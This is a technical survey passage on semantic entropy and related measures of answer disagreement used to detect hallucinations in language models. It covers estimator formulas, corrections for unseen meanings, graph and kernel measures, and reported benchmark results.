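Deciding whether one answer entails another takes a second model. Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa-large, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to label pairs of sentences as entailment, contradiction or neutral. They joined the question to each answer before the comparison. To check the model's accuracy, they labeled 300 samples by hand from each of their two question sets, TriviaQA and CoQA. DeBERTa correctly labeled 92.7% of the TriviaQA samples and about 95% of the CoQA samples.

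A general chat model can also judge entailment. Farquhar and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the question and two possible answers and asked whether the first answer entailed the second. They chose GPT-3.5 for their main experiments because its judgments agreed well with those of human raters.

McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) ran a larger check in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, using 131 questions with more than one correct answer, such as "Name a continent on Earth". GPT-4o mini answered each question 100 times, and a person sorted the answers by meaning. The table shows how often each judge's clusters agreed with the person's on whether two answers had the same meaning.

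| Judge | Answers with several meanings | Answers with one meaning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, with the question | 84% | 80% |
| A newer DeBERTa model, without the question | 85% | 89% |

When the person put all the answers in one cluster, any pair that a model separated was a false split. GPT-4o mini separated a fifth of these pairs, which would make the model that wrote the answers seem uncertain where it was not. DeBERTa did well even without the question in its input.

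Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, found that the code from the 2024 study occasionally put two identical answers in different clusters because DeBERTa had misjudged them. Merging identical strings before calling the judge prevents this error and reduces the number of checks.

*A statistically consistent measure of semantic uncertainty using Language Models* (2025) treats each judgment of whether two answers match as possibly wrong. It applies spectral clustering, which looks for groups with many matches inside them and few between them, so one wrong judgment does not necessarily split a cluster. The paper proves that, as the number of answers grows, the estimated entropy approaches the value that error-free clusters would give, but the proof assumes that the number of clusters is known.

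Ten answers need at most 45 comparisons, when all of them differ. These take little compute with a small judge. Kuhn and colleagues note that one DeBERTa comparison took less time than generating a single token with the main model. Sampling uses most of the compute, especially with a reasoning model.

### With and without token probabilities

The third step has two common versions. If the interface returns token probabilities, the program gives each sampled answer $a$ a weight $w(a)$, adds up the weights in each cluster and divides by the total:

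$$\hat p(c) = \frac{\sum_{a \in c} w(a)}{\sum_{a} w(a)}$$

Farquhar and colleagues weighted each answer by the geometric mean of its token probabilities. They then divided each weight by the total, because geometric means can add up to more than 1.

Discrete semantic entropy uses only the share of answers in each cluster:

$$\hat p(c) = \frac{M_c}{M}$$

where $M_c$ is the number of answers in cluster $c$. This is the version in the sotorasib example. Ciosek and colleagues call it histogram semantic entropy, and Hoche and colleagues call it cluster-assignment entropy.

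An advantage of the discrete version is that its shares approach the true probabilities of the meanings as the number of answers grows, while weights based on geometric means may not. Suppose that a model answers "Paris", a single token, with a probability of 0.9 and one particular ten-token sentence about Lyon with a probability of 0.1. The geometric mean for the sentence is $0.1^{1/10}$, or 0.79. The two meanings then get probabilities of 0.53 and 0.47, which give an entropy of 0.69 nats instead of the true 0.33. Using the full probabilities as weights avoids this distortion but again penalizes long answers.

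The versions perform similarly in practice. Farquhar and colleagues found similar results with and without token probabilities. Ciosek and colleagues compared the versions on three open models and four question sets. With five samples per question, counting gave an AUROC within 0.012 of the length-normalized version in all 12 combinations of model and question set. McCabe and colleagues found that the two methods assigned nearly the same probabilities to the clusters.

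*Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) covers several models, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. For one model, the discrete version, which relies on counting, had the higher AUROC on all eight question sets, averaging 0.632 against 0.577. Users of closed models therefore seem to lose little by having to count.

### The formula printed in 2023

The 2023 paper by Kuhn and colleagues has a different formula for the last step:

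$$-\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{i=1}^{|C|} \ln p(C_i \mid x)$$

Here $|C|$ is the number of distinct clusters. This estimator of the entropy is biased, although the paper describes it as unbiased. For two clusters with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, it gives (0.105 + 2.303) / 2 = 1.20 nats. The actual entropy is 0.33 nats, and the entropy of a distribution over two clusters cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats.

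The formula wrongly gives every cluster the same weight, whereas entropy weights each one by its probability. This can reverse the order of two questions ranked by uncertainty. If a model splits evenly between two meanings, the formula gives 0.69, which is correct. If the model gives one meaning a probability of 0.99 and the other 0.01, and both appear in the sample, the entropy is only 0.06, but the formula gives 2.31, more than three times its value for the even split.

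Aichberger, Schweighofer and colleagues (2024) identified the problem in *Semantically Diverse Language Generation for Uncertainty Estimation in Language Models*. They explained that a plain average is valid only for clusters drawn at random according to their probabilities, and that a program can draw answers but not clusters. Strictly, drawing an answer and noting its cluster does draw a cluster at random, but the average must then count a cluster each time it is drawn. If nine of ten answers fall in the first cluster, averaging over all ten gives the correct value, 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.33.

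Their correction estimates each cluster's probability from its share of the answers, then weights the logarithm of that probability by the probability itself. Without token probabilities, this is the same as discrete semantic entropy. In their experiments, it predicted mistakes better than the version Kuhn and colleagues implemented. Farquhar and colleagues also weight the clusters correctly, and newer work such as *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) uses the corrected estimator with ten samples. The corrected estimator is preferable to the formula in the 2023 paper.

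The old version still worked fairly well, probably because it rises when rare clusters appear, and questions the model gets wrong tend to produce more clusters. On TriviaQA, Kuhn and colleagues found an average of 3.89 clusters among ten answers when the model was wrong and 1.89 when it was right.

### What ten samples miss

Even the correct formula can only use meanings that appear in the sampled answers. A meaning with a probability of 0.1 is absent from all ten answers with probability $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%, and one with a probability of 0.05 is absent about 60% of the time. Reducing the chance of missing the 0.1 meaning to below 5% would take 29 answers.

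The discrete estimate therefore tends to be too low. If a model gives two meanings probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the rarer meaning is missing from 35% of samples of ten, and the estimate is then zero. In some other samples the rarer meaning is overrepresented and the estimate is too high, but not by enough to offset the zeros. On average, the estimate is 0.27 nats, compared with a true value of 0.33.

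A standard approximation puts the average shortfall at

$$\frac{K-1}{2M}$$

where $K$ is the number of meanings the model could give. For two meanings and ten answers this is 0.05, close to the actual 0.06. With five meanings it is 0.20. The shortfall varies between questions, so it can change their order as well as lower their scores.

McCabe and colleagues tested five open models with 3.8 to 12 billion parameters and found that estimates of semantic entropy from ten answers were too low on average. A model's true semantic entropy for a question is unknown, so they used an estimate from 100 answers, with token probabilities, as the reference. Using token probabilities did not remove the problem, because they are available only for answers the model has produced.

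The judge can, however, raise the entropy by mistakenly splitting a cluster, so a score from ten answers and an imperfect judge may be too high or too low.

Aichberger and colleagues deliberately search for the missing meanings. Their method looks for the words that matter most to an answer's meaning, such as "Einstein" in a sentence about who proposed relativity. It replaces one of these words with a likely alternative and lets the model continue from there. It then reweights each new answer to correct for having made it more likely. Calculating the weights requires token probabilities, so the method can't be used with a model that doesn't provide them.

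### Estimating the number of unseen meanings

Ecologists face a similar problem when they try to estimate how many species live in a forest from a limited number of sightings. Their solution relies on the species that they have seen only once. If many sightings are one-offs, there are probably more species to find. The Good–Turing estimate of coverage, the share of the total probability that belongs to meanings already seen, is

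$$\hat C = 1 - \frac{f_1}{M}$$

where $f_1$ is the number of clusters with a single answer. In the sotorasib example, only the EGFR cluster has one answer, so the estimated coverage is 0.9.

The Chao–Shen estimator uses this coverage to correct the entropy:

$$\hat H = -\sum_c \frac{\hat C \hat p(c) \ln\!\big(\hat C \hat p(c)\big)}{1 - \big(1 - \hat C \hat p(c)\big)^M}$$

It first shrinks the probabilities from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.54, 0.27 and 0.09, leaving a tenth for unseen meanings. It then divides each term in the entropy sum by the chance that a meaning with that probability would appear at least once in ten answers. That chance is nearly 1 for the largest cluster, so its term hardly changes. It is only 0.61 for the smallest, whose term grows to account for similarly rare meanings that the sample missed. The entropy estimate rises from 0.90 to 1.06 nats.

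Good–Turing has two weaknesses with so few answers. If no cluster has exactly one answer, it gives an estimate of zero missing meanings. If every answer is alone in its cluster, the estimated coverage is zero and the formula gives no usable result. McCabe and colleagues therefore combine it with a graded count of meanings based on the entailment probabilities between all pairs of answers. Their hybrid uses the higher of the two counts, or the graded count alone when every answer is in its own cluster.

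The next table shows the mean squared error of three estimates from ten answers, measured against the reference from 100 answers. Each figure is an average over the five models.

| Question set | Discrete | Chao–Shen | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension) | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Questions with several correct answers | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.47 |
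| BioASQ (biomedical questions) | 1.79 | 1.08 | 0.77 |

The hybrid had the lowest error for every model and question set, but its estimate can be too high when a very rare meaning appears early. For three questions, Gemma 3 gave only two meanings in 100 answers, and both appeared among the first ten. The hybrid estimate was about ten times the reference value. Token probabilities would help by showing that the second meaning was rare.

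More accurate estimates of semantic entropy were also somewhat better at detecting wrong answers. When McCabe and colleagues ranked 11 methods by AUROC, allowing for statistical uncertainty, the hybrid entropy came fourth or fifth and both ordinary versions of semantic entropy came between seventh and eleventh. The hybrid's estimate of the number of meanings ranked between first and fourth. A user could therefore use the estimated number of meanings instead of the entropy.

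Predictive entropy, which treats each wording as a separate answer, comes third or fourth in the same ranking. The paper does not explain this result, which conflicts with the main argument for clustering.

### A Bayesian estimate

Ciosek and colleagues start from a prior belief about how a model spreads its probability over $K$ meanings and update it with each answer. In the basic version, every meaning starts with a small count $\alpha$, to which the program adds the number of answers with that meaning. With $\alpha = 1$, the expected entropy is

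$$E[H] = h(A) - \sum_{j=1}^{K} \frac{a_j}{A}\, h(a_j)$$

where $a_j$ is one more than the number of answers with meaning $j$, $A$ is the sum of all the $a_j$, and $h(n) = 1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{n}$.

For clusters of 6, 3 and 1 answers, the estimated entropy is 0.91 nats if only three meanings are possible and 1.22 nats if there are two more that the sample missed. The estimate depends heavily on the assumed number of meanings, and the researchers use 200 training questions to estimate how often each number occurs.

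The full version also uses token probabilities. A meaning must be at least as probable as all its different sampled wordings combined, which rules out many distributions. Even one answer is therefore informative, because if it has a probability of 0.95, all other meanings together can have at most 0.05. The table gives average AUROC over three open models and four question sets.

| Answers per question | Discrete | Bayesian, with token probabilities |
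|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.703 |
| 2 | 0.677 | 0.749 |
| 5 | 0.765 | 0.781 |

The advantage shrinks quickly as the number of answers grows. The program can also keep sampling until its estimate is precise enough, so it samples more answers for hard questions than for easy ones. With this rule, the method needed 59% as many answers as earlier estimators to reach the same AUROC. Users without token probabilities could apply the basic version and the stopping rule, but the published results rely on those probabilities, which the researchers call key to good performance.

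### Results from 2023 and 2024

The first experiments used OPT models with up to 30 billion parameters. Kuhn and colleagues sampled ten answers to each of about 8,000 questions from TriviaQA and a similar number from CoQA. They counted an answer as correct if it shared a long enough sequence of words with the reference answer. For the largest model, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA.

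Length-normalized predictive entropy, which ignores meaning, scored 0.80 and 0.75. Clustering therefore improved the results only slightly, perhaps because the answers were short and left little room for paraphrase. The faulty formula may also have lowered semantic entropy's scores. Counting clusters scored 0.79 and 0.66.

The gain was much larger in the 2024 study. Farquhar and colleagues tested six chat models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families on each of five question sets. They asked for full-sentence answers. They withheld the passages that came with some questions because the models would otherwise have made too few mistakes. GPT-4 graded the answers against the references.

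| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True), with solved examples in the prompt | 0.698 |
| Predictive entropy, length-normalized | 0.691 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal values | 0.687 |

Semantic entropy scored between 0.78 and 0.81 for every model family and size. P(True) seemed to improve as models grew, so the gap between the two methods might be smaller for today's models.

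Longer answers probably explain part of the difference from 2023, since a sentence can be phrased in more ways than a name. But answer length can't explain why McCabe and colleagues found that predictive entropy outperformed semantic entropy, because they also asked for one-sentence answers. One reason might be that the 2024 study normalized log-probabilities by length, which can discard useful information when longer answers are more often wrong.

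### Long answers

A biography makes many claims, and two biographies of the same person rarely make exactly the same ones. Comparing whole texts would put almost every sample in its own cluster. Sampling one sentence again doesn't work either, because the model may write about the person's family one time and career the next. Farquhar and colleagues therefore check each claim separately:

1. A language model breaks the text into individual factual claims.
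2. For each claim, a model writes six questions to which the claim could be the answer.
3. The original model answers each question three times, in a few words.
4. The program computes the discrete semantic entropy of the three new answers and the original claim together.
5. The average over the six questions is the claim's score.

With four answers, the entropy is at most ln 4, or 1.39 nats. Suppose all four answers agree on three of the questions (0 each), split three to one on two others (0.56 each) and all differ on the last (1.39). The claim's score is then the mean, (0 + 0 + 0 + 0.56 + 0.56 + 1.39) / 6 = 0.42.

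They tested the method on GPT-4's biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little other coverage. The biographies contained 150 claims, of which 45 were wrong. DeBERTa compared the answers using the looser rule mentioned earlier, under which entailment in one direction can be enough for two answers to count as having the same meaning. GPT-4 often declined to answer, so if more than half the replies to a question contained a phrase such as "not available", the program assigned that question the maximum entropy.

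The method had a higher AUROC than either asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true or using a version of P(True) based on ten yes-or-no replies. It also gave better accuracy when users rejected few claims, but P(True) was slightly ahead once they rejected the most doubtful 20%. The test was small, with only 45 wrong claims from one model. Most of the method's errors came from the second step, because some questions did not address the main point of the claim.

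It also requires many model outputs. Generating eighteen new answers per claim means 2,700 answers for the whole test, or about 130 for each biography, plus the requests that extract claims and write questions.

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) uses an approach that takes less computation. It samples the whole text 25 times and uses DeBERTa to classify each sample as entailing a claim, contradicting it or doing neither. The score is the entropy over these three groups. The method reuses the same 25 samples for every claim and needs no written questions. But a sample that leaves a fact out counts as disagreement. If 13 samples repeat a true claim and 12 don't mention it, the entropy is 0.69 nats, although none of them contradicts it. If all 25 contradict the claim, the entropy is zero, so the user would also need to check which group the samples fall into.

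### Tests on newer models

Results on recent models are much weaker. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.3 70B and three OpenAI models, the newest being GPT-5.4, on seven question sets of 30 to 200 examples each. They sampled ten answers per question at temperature 1, or 20 for the images of handwritten checks. The table gives AUROC for GPT-5.4. The hybrid is McCabe and colleagues' correction for unseen meanings, the graded version measures how similar the answers are without clustering them, and the token score combines token probabilities from all the samples.

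| Question set | Semantic entropy | Hybrid | Graded version | Token score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and law | 0.507 | 0.507 | 0.538 | 0.721 |
| AmbigQA (ambiguous questions) | 0.623 | 0.634 | 0.629 | 0.630 |
| Financial summaries | 0.492 | 0.492 | 0.750 | 0.560 |
| HotpotQA | 0.624 | 0.628 | 0.668 | 0.709 |
| SQuAD | 0.481 | 0.481 | 0.549 | 0.745 |
| Questions on long filings | 0.620 | 0.595 | 0.620 | 0.685 |
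| Handwritten checks | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.774 | 0.812 |

Semantic entropy was close to chance on four of the seven sets, mainly because the answers often formed a single cluster even when they were wrong, which makes the score zero. The share of wrong answers for which this happened ranged from 39% on AmbigQA to 99% on the financial summaries. The correction for unseen meanings could not help much, because it infers missing meanings from answers that appear only once, and a sample with a single cluster has none.

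But part of the failure may come from how Pawar and colleagues formed the clusters. They converted each answer into a list of numbers called an embedding and grouped answers with similar enough embeddings, instead of testing entailment. Two summaries that differ only in a company's name or a figure can have very similar embeddings. This is likely for the financial summaries, which the researchers wrote around entities that are easy to confuse. The graded version used the same embeddings and reached 0.750 on these summaries, so the answers did differ in informative ways that the clusters didn't capture. An entailment judge might have separated more of them.

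The test also provides little evidence about GPT-5.4 when it reasons. Pawar and colleagues collected log-probabilities, which OpenAI returns only with reasoning off, so the model presumably answered directly. The question sets are small too, and on each one the best method's margin of error overlapped with at least one other method's.

Other recent results are also below those of 2024. Across the eight question sets in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, discrete semantic entropy ranged from 0.533 on arithmetic word problems to 0.759 on TriviaQA. It averaged 0.632, compared with 0.620 for length-normalized predictive entropy, so clustering added almost nothing. *BEACON* (2026) reports 0.595 for semantic entropy on its own benchmark and 0.825 for the best run of a detector that combines semantic entropy with 30 other features.

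These studies use different questions and judges, so they don't prove that changes in models have made semantic entropy less effective. A decline would make sense if newer models give the same answer more often when sampled repeatedly. Post-training narrows the range of a model's answers, which leaves less variation in meaning for semantic entropy to measure. Agreement among samples can still be useful, as it was in the test of Qwen3-32B on multiple-choice questions.

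For GPT-5.4, the token score beat semantic entropy on all seven question sets, but users of GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 can't compute the token score. They can compute the graded version, which needs only the text of the answers and did at least as well as semantic entropy on every set.

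## Other measures of disagreement in meaning

Semantic entropy treats two answers as either the same or different. A model that answers "1998" and "1 October 1998" can therefore get the same score as one that answers "1998" and "1989". Graded measures give each pair of answers a similarity, usually from 0 to 1, and compute a score from all the similarities. Most of them don't cluster the answers, so the score doesn't depend on whether "close enough" is transitive or on the order of comparison.

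Clustering works especially badly when answers are long, because a longer answer has more details that can differ. *Beyond Semantic Entropy* (Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) reports a rank correlation of 0.83 between answer length and the number of clusters when Llama 3.1 8B answered questions from SQuAD. If ten answers each fall into their own cluster, discrete semantic entropy is ln 10, whether the answers nearly agree or have nothing in common.

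### Graph measures

Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023), in *Generating with Confidence*, proposed three graded measures that need only the text of the answers. They treat $m$ sampled answers as points in a network and give the link between answers $i$ and $j$ a weight $w_{ij}$, the similarity of the two answers averaged over both directions. The degree of an answer is its total similarity to all the answers, including itself:

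$$d_i = \sum_{j=1}^{m} w_{ij}$$

The degree measure is the average distance between answers, where distance is one minus similarity:

$$U_{\text{deg}} = 1 - \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i=1}^{m} d_i$$

The eigenvalue measure estimates how many meanings the answers contain. Let $W$ be the table of similarities and $D$ a table with the degrees on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The measure uses the eigenvalues $\lambda_k$ of a matrix called the normalized graph Laplacian:

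$$L = I - D^{-1/2} W D^{-1/2}, \qquad U_{\text{eig}} = \sum_{k=1}^{m} \max(0,\, 1-\lambda_k)$$

Each separate group of answers produces one eigenvalue of 0, which adds 1 to the sum. If similarities are 1 within clusters and 0 between them, the sum is the number of clusters. Intermediate similarities give fractional sums.

The third measure, eccentricity, uses the Laplacian's eigenvectors to give each answer a position $v_j$ in space. It then measures how far the answers lie from their average position $\bar v$:

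$$U_{\text{ecc}} = \sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{m} \lVert v_j - \bar v \rVert^2}$$

A model asked the earlier question of when BSkyB launched its digital service might answer "1998" once and "1 October 1998" twice. If the year and the full date have a similarity of 0.7, the degrees are 2.4, 2.7 and 2.7. The average distance is then 1 − 7.8/9 = 0.13, and the eigenvalue measure is 1.16, or slightly more than one meaning. If the similarity is 0, as under strict clustering, the average distance is 0.44 and the eigenvalue measure is 2.

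The similarities can come from shared words or from an entailment model such as DeBERTa. Lin, Trivedi and Sun found that this choice mattered more than the choice among the three measures. The probability of entailment worked best, and similarity based on a lack of contradiction did worse because poor answers often don't contradict each other. For example, one model was asked why the plague of Athens was so devastating and gave replies such as "There's no cure", "a large flock of birds" and "because they were", which looked fairly consistent under the contradiction-based similarity.

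The researchers sampled 20 answers per question from four models, including GPT-3.5. When GPT-3.5 answered questions about passages from CoQA, rejecting answers by the number of clusters gave an area under the rejection accuracy curve of 0.81, compared with 0.80 for rejecting at random. A graph measure reached about 0.89, and a perfect ranking would have reached 0.97. The researchers ran semantic entropy only on open models, where the comparison was less one-sided. On TriviaQA, the degree measure scored 0.85 and semantic entropy 0.79 with LLaMA 13B, but with Llama 2 the degree measure scored 0.93 and semantic entropy 0.94.

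### Kernel language entropy

Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel Language Entropy*, compute an entropy directly from the similarities. They put the similarities in a matrix $K$, called a kernel, and scale it so that its diagonal adds up to 1 (a "unit trace"). If no eigenvalue is negative, the eigenvalues $\lambda_k$ behave like probabilities, because they also add up to 1. The score is their entropy, which physicists call the von Neumann entropy:

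$$H(K) = -\sum_{k} \lambda_k \ln \lambda_k$$

For the three BSkyB answers, the simplest kernel is the similarity table divided by three:

$$K = \frac{1}{3}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.7 & 0.7 \\ 0.7 & 1 & 1 \\ 0.7 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Its eigenvalues are about 0.87, 0.13 and 0, so the entropy is 0.87 × 0.14 + 0.13 × 2.04 = 0.39 nats. If the similarity between the year and the date is 0, the eigenvalues are 2/3, 1/3 and 0. The two nonzero eigenvalues are the shares of the two clusters, so the entropy equals discrete semantic entropy, 0.64 nats.

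| Similarity of "1998" and "1 October 1998" | Average distance | Eigenvalue measure | Kernel entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.44 | 2.00 | 0.64 |
| 0.7 | 0.13 | 1.16 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Nikitin and colleagues prove that kernel language entropy, with a suitable kernel, can reproduce semantic entropy for any set of clusters. It is therefore more flexible than semantic entropy, though not necessarily better at finding mistakes.

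A raw similarity table doesn't always work as a kernel. Suppose "Poland" has a similarity of 0.9 to both "Warsaw" and "Kraków", while the two cities have a similarity of 0. After scaling, one eigenvalue is −0.09, and a negative number has no real logarithm. The researchers avoid this with a heat kernel, which never has negative eigenvalues:

$$K_t = e^{-tL}, \qquad L = D - W$$

Each link's weight is the sum of the scores for the two directions, where entailment scores 1, a neutral verdict 0.5 and contradiction 0. The setting $t$ controls how far similarity spreads through the network. When $t$ is close to 0, even identical answers count as separate, and when it is very large, all connected answers merge. A user can choose $t$ using marked questions or a simulation that adds links to an empty network one by one. The two approaches gave similar results.

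The main test covered 12 models and five question sets, with ten answers per question. The heat kernel version, which needs only text, performed best overall. The table averages the published AUROC values for the two largest models over the five question sets.

| Method | Llama 2 70B Chat | Falcon 40B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel language entropy | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| P(True) | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Discrete semantic entropy | 0.70 | 0.75 |

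Nguyen and colleagues did not find this advantage in their 2025 tests. On Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-3-mini, the heat kernel version had average AUROCs of 0.78 and 0.77, compared with 0.79 and 0.80 for discrete semantic entropy. They prompted the models to answer "as briefly as possible", which may have left few partly similar answers for the kernel to use.

Nguyen and colleagues also object that the number of calculations grows with the cube of the number of answers. Ten answers require about a thousand elementary operations, which is negligible compared with generating the answers. *Kernel Token Contradiction* (2026) applies the same kind of entropy to the candidate tokens at each position instead of to whole answers, so it needs token probabilities, which many closed models do not provide.

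### Nearest neighbors

Nguyen and colleagues' own measure, semantic nearest neighbor entropy, gives extra weight to the answers most similar to each other:

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln \sum_{j=1}^{n} \exp\!\left(\frac{f(a_i, a_j)}{\tau}\right)$$

Here $f$ is the similarity of two answers and $\tau$ is a scale setting. When $\tau$ is small, each answer's closest matches dominate the inner sum, so one odd answer affects the result less than it would affect a plain average. With $\tau = 1$, the BSkyB answers score −1.76 at a similarity of 0, −1.98 at 0.7 and −2.10 at 1. A higher value indicates more disagreement, but the values have no meaning on their own.

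The measure needs only text. Its average AUROC over five question sets was 0.01 to 0.04 higher than that of discrete semantic entropy for each of the six models tested. The gain was much larger for summaries, where clustering fails. On a scale where a random ranking scores 0 and a perfect one 1, the new measure scored 0.64 on Phi-3-mini's summaries and discrete semantic entropy scored 0.37, when the researchers judged quality by a model-based comparison with reference summaries.

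The gain on questions is hard to interpret for two reasons. The default similarity measure was ROUGE-L, which is based on how many words two texts share in the same order, and the researchers also graded answers by word overlap with the reference, so the score and the grades could share the same errors. Word overlap is also a poor guide to meaning when a single "not" or a changed figure reverses a claim.

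The other problem is a discrepancy in the results at $\tau = 100$. At that setting, the formula ranks questions almost exactly as average similarity does, yet the paper reports an AUROC of 0.834 for the formula on Phi-3-mini and only 0.75 for average ROUGE-L similarity. The two computations must differ in some detail, which may account for part of the improvement.

Pawar and colleagues' results for GPT-5.4 also favor graded similarity over clusters.

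### Scores for a single answer

All the measures so far describe how uncertain the model is about a question. A user who has received one answer needs to know how well that answer agrees with the others. Lin, Trivedi and Sun call the first quantity uncertainty and the second confidence. Their degree measure provides both, since the confidence in answer $j$ is its average similarity to all the answers, $d_j/m$. In the BSkyB example, this is 0.9 for the full date and 0.8 for the year.

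A confidence score can do well on a benchmark by measuring only how hard each question is. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) simulated questions of varying difficulty with ten answers each, and gave every answer a confidence equal to the chance of answering its question correctly. This score had an AUROC of 0.83 because it ranked easy questions above hard ones, but it could not help anyone choose between two answers to the same question, since both had the same confidence.

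Qiu and Miikkulainen (2024), in *Semantic Density*, score an answer $a$ by how much support it has among sampled reference answers $a_i$:

$$SD(a) = \frac{\sum_i q_i\, k(a, a_i)}{\sum_i q_i}, \qquad k = p_{\text{entail}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\, p_{\text{neutral}}$$

An entailment model supplies the probabilities used to compute $k$, which is 1 for answers with the same meaning, 0.5 for unrelated ones and 0 for contradictory ones. The weight $q_i$ is the geometric mean of the reference answer's token probabilities. Without token probabilities, a user can replace $q_i$ with the number of times the answer appeared, but this requires more samples.

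In the sotorasib example, six answers named G12C, three G12D and one EGFR. Semantic entropy is 0.90 nats whichever answer the user received. If the entailment model classifies the three targets as contradictory, the text-only semantic density is 0.6 for G12C, 0.3 for G12D and 0.1 for EGFR. But the half credit for unrelated answers can mislead. If ten different answers are all neutral toward each other, each has a density of 0.55, nearly as high as the 0.6 for G12C, which most answers named.

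Qiu and Miikkulainen tested seven open models on four question sets, and semantic density had the highest AUROC in 26 of the 28 combinations. For Llama 3 70B, it averaged 0.78, compared with 0.73 for the degree measure and 0.62 for semantic entropy. The test scored several answers to each question, but semantic entropy gives each question a single score, so it couldn't separate right from wrong answers to the same question. The published results depend on token probabilities and a decoding method designed to produce different answers, so they don't show how well the text-only version works.

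*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) measures disagreement for each sentence of a longer text. It generates the main text, then samples 20 more responses to the same request and checks every sentence of the main text against each sample. In one version, a language model judges whether the sample supports the sentence. "Yes" counts as 0, "No" as 1 and anything else as 0.5, and the sentence's score is the average. A sentence with 14 replies of "Yes", five of "No" and one unclear reply scores 5.5/20, or 0.28.

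A cheaper version uses an entailment model and averages the probability of contradiction, calculated as if the neutral verdict did not exist:

$$\frac{p_{\text{contradict}}}{p_{\text{entail}} + p_{\text{contradict}}}$$

This formula can treat an omission as disagreement. If a sample doesn't mention a fact, the entailment model might assign 0.96 to neutral, 0.03 to contradiction and 0.01 to entailment, and the formula gives 0.75. The version that uses a language model has a similar weakness, because a sample that omits a fact doesn't support it, so the answer is "No".

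Manakul and colleagues tested the method on 238 encyclopedia-style passages that GPT-3 had written, mostly about people. Human annotators labeled 1,908 sentences and judged 27% of them accurate. The table shows how well each score identified the accurate sentences, measured by the area under the precision–recall curve. Random scoring would give 0.27.

| Score | Area |
|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT, language model as judge | 0.67 |
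| SelfCheckGPT, entailment model | 0.66 |
| GPT-3's token probabilities, averaged | 0.54 |
| LLaMA 30B's token probabilities for the same text, best version | 0.43 |

SelfCheckGPT used only generated text and still did better than GPT-3's own token probabilities. The last row shows results for another workaround for closed models, in which an open model computes probabilities for text the closed model wrote. This approach did much worse, probably because the two models word things differently.

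With about eight sentences per passage and 20 samples, the language model makes about 160 judgments per passage. Most of these judgments are avoidable, since cutting the samples to four lowered the correlation with human ratings of whole passages only from 0.78 to 0.76. The entailment version needs far less computation and was nearly as accurate.

### Steering samples toward other meanings

Better measures of similarity can't help if the sample leaves out a meaning the model could have given. Aichberger and colleagues, who search for such meanings by replacing a word in the first answer, choose the change by three criteria:

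- how much the original word contributes to the meaning, according to an entailment model
- how far the replacement would push the answer toward contradicting the original
- how probable the language model considers the replacement at that point

Averaging the three gave good results without further tuning. On CoQA, ten steered answers contained 74% more clusters than ten ordinary samples. Steering also reduced computation by at least 15% to 33%, depending on the question set, because the model reuses the text before the changed word.

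The additional meanings did not always improve the score. The table shows AUROC averaged over four OPT models, with the correct entropy formula for both kinds of sampling.

| Question set | Ordinary sampling | Steered sampling |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| TriviaQA | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| CoQA | 0.76 | 0.76 |

Nearly all the improvement was on TruthfulQA, where the answers were full sentences. That result may depend heavily on the grading, which counted an answer as right only if its word overlap with a true reference was much higher than with a false one. *The Confidence Manifold* found that ordinary semantic entropy did only slightly better than chance on the same benchmark.

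Steering requires token probabilities and a way to make the model continue from a chosen opening. Users of closed models can vary the prompt instead, for example by asking for step-by-step reasoning in some requests. However, the share of answers with a given meaning then no longer estimates how often the model would give such answers to the original prompt, and users have no token probabilities with which to correct the estimate.

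Repeated sampling takes a lot of compute, so researchers have also trained semantic entropy probes, which predict semantic entropy from a model's activations during a single answer. Users of closed models can't use these probes because they can't see the activations.

### Joining stated confidence with agreement

Agreement and stated confidence need only text, so a user of any closed model can combine them. Xiong and colleagues used a weighted vote. The model answers a question $M$ times and states a confidence $c_i$ with each answer $a_i$. The confidence in answer $a$ is the share of all the stated confidence that belongs to it:

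$$C(a) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}[a_i = a]\, c_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{M} c_i}$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[a_i = a]$ is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model answers an arithmetic problem five times. It gives 12 three times, with confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, and 15 twice, with 0.6 and 0.5. The weighted confidence in 12 is 2.6/3.7 = 0.70, compared with 0.60 from counting alone. If the model had stated 0.6 for each answer of 12 and 0.95 for each answer of 15, then 15 would have had the higher weighted confidence, at 1.9/3.7 = 0.51.

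In practice, weighting often changes the result little because the stated confidences are so similar. If every confidence is between 0.8 and 1, a three-to-two majority has a weighted confidence between 0.55 and 0.65. The formula also discards the overall level of confidence. Five matching answers score 1 whether the stated confidence was 50% or 95% each time.

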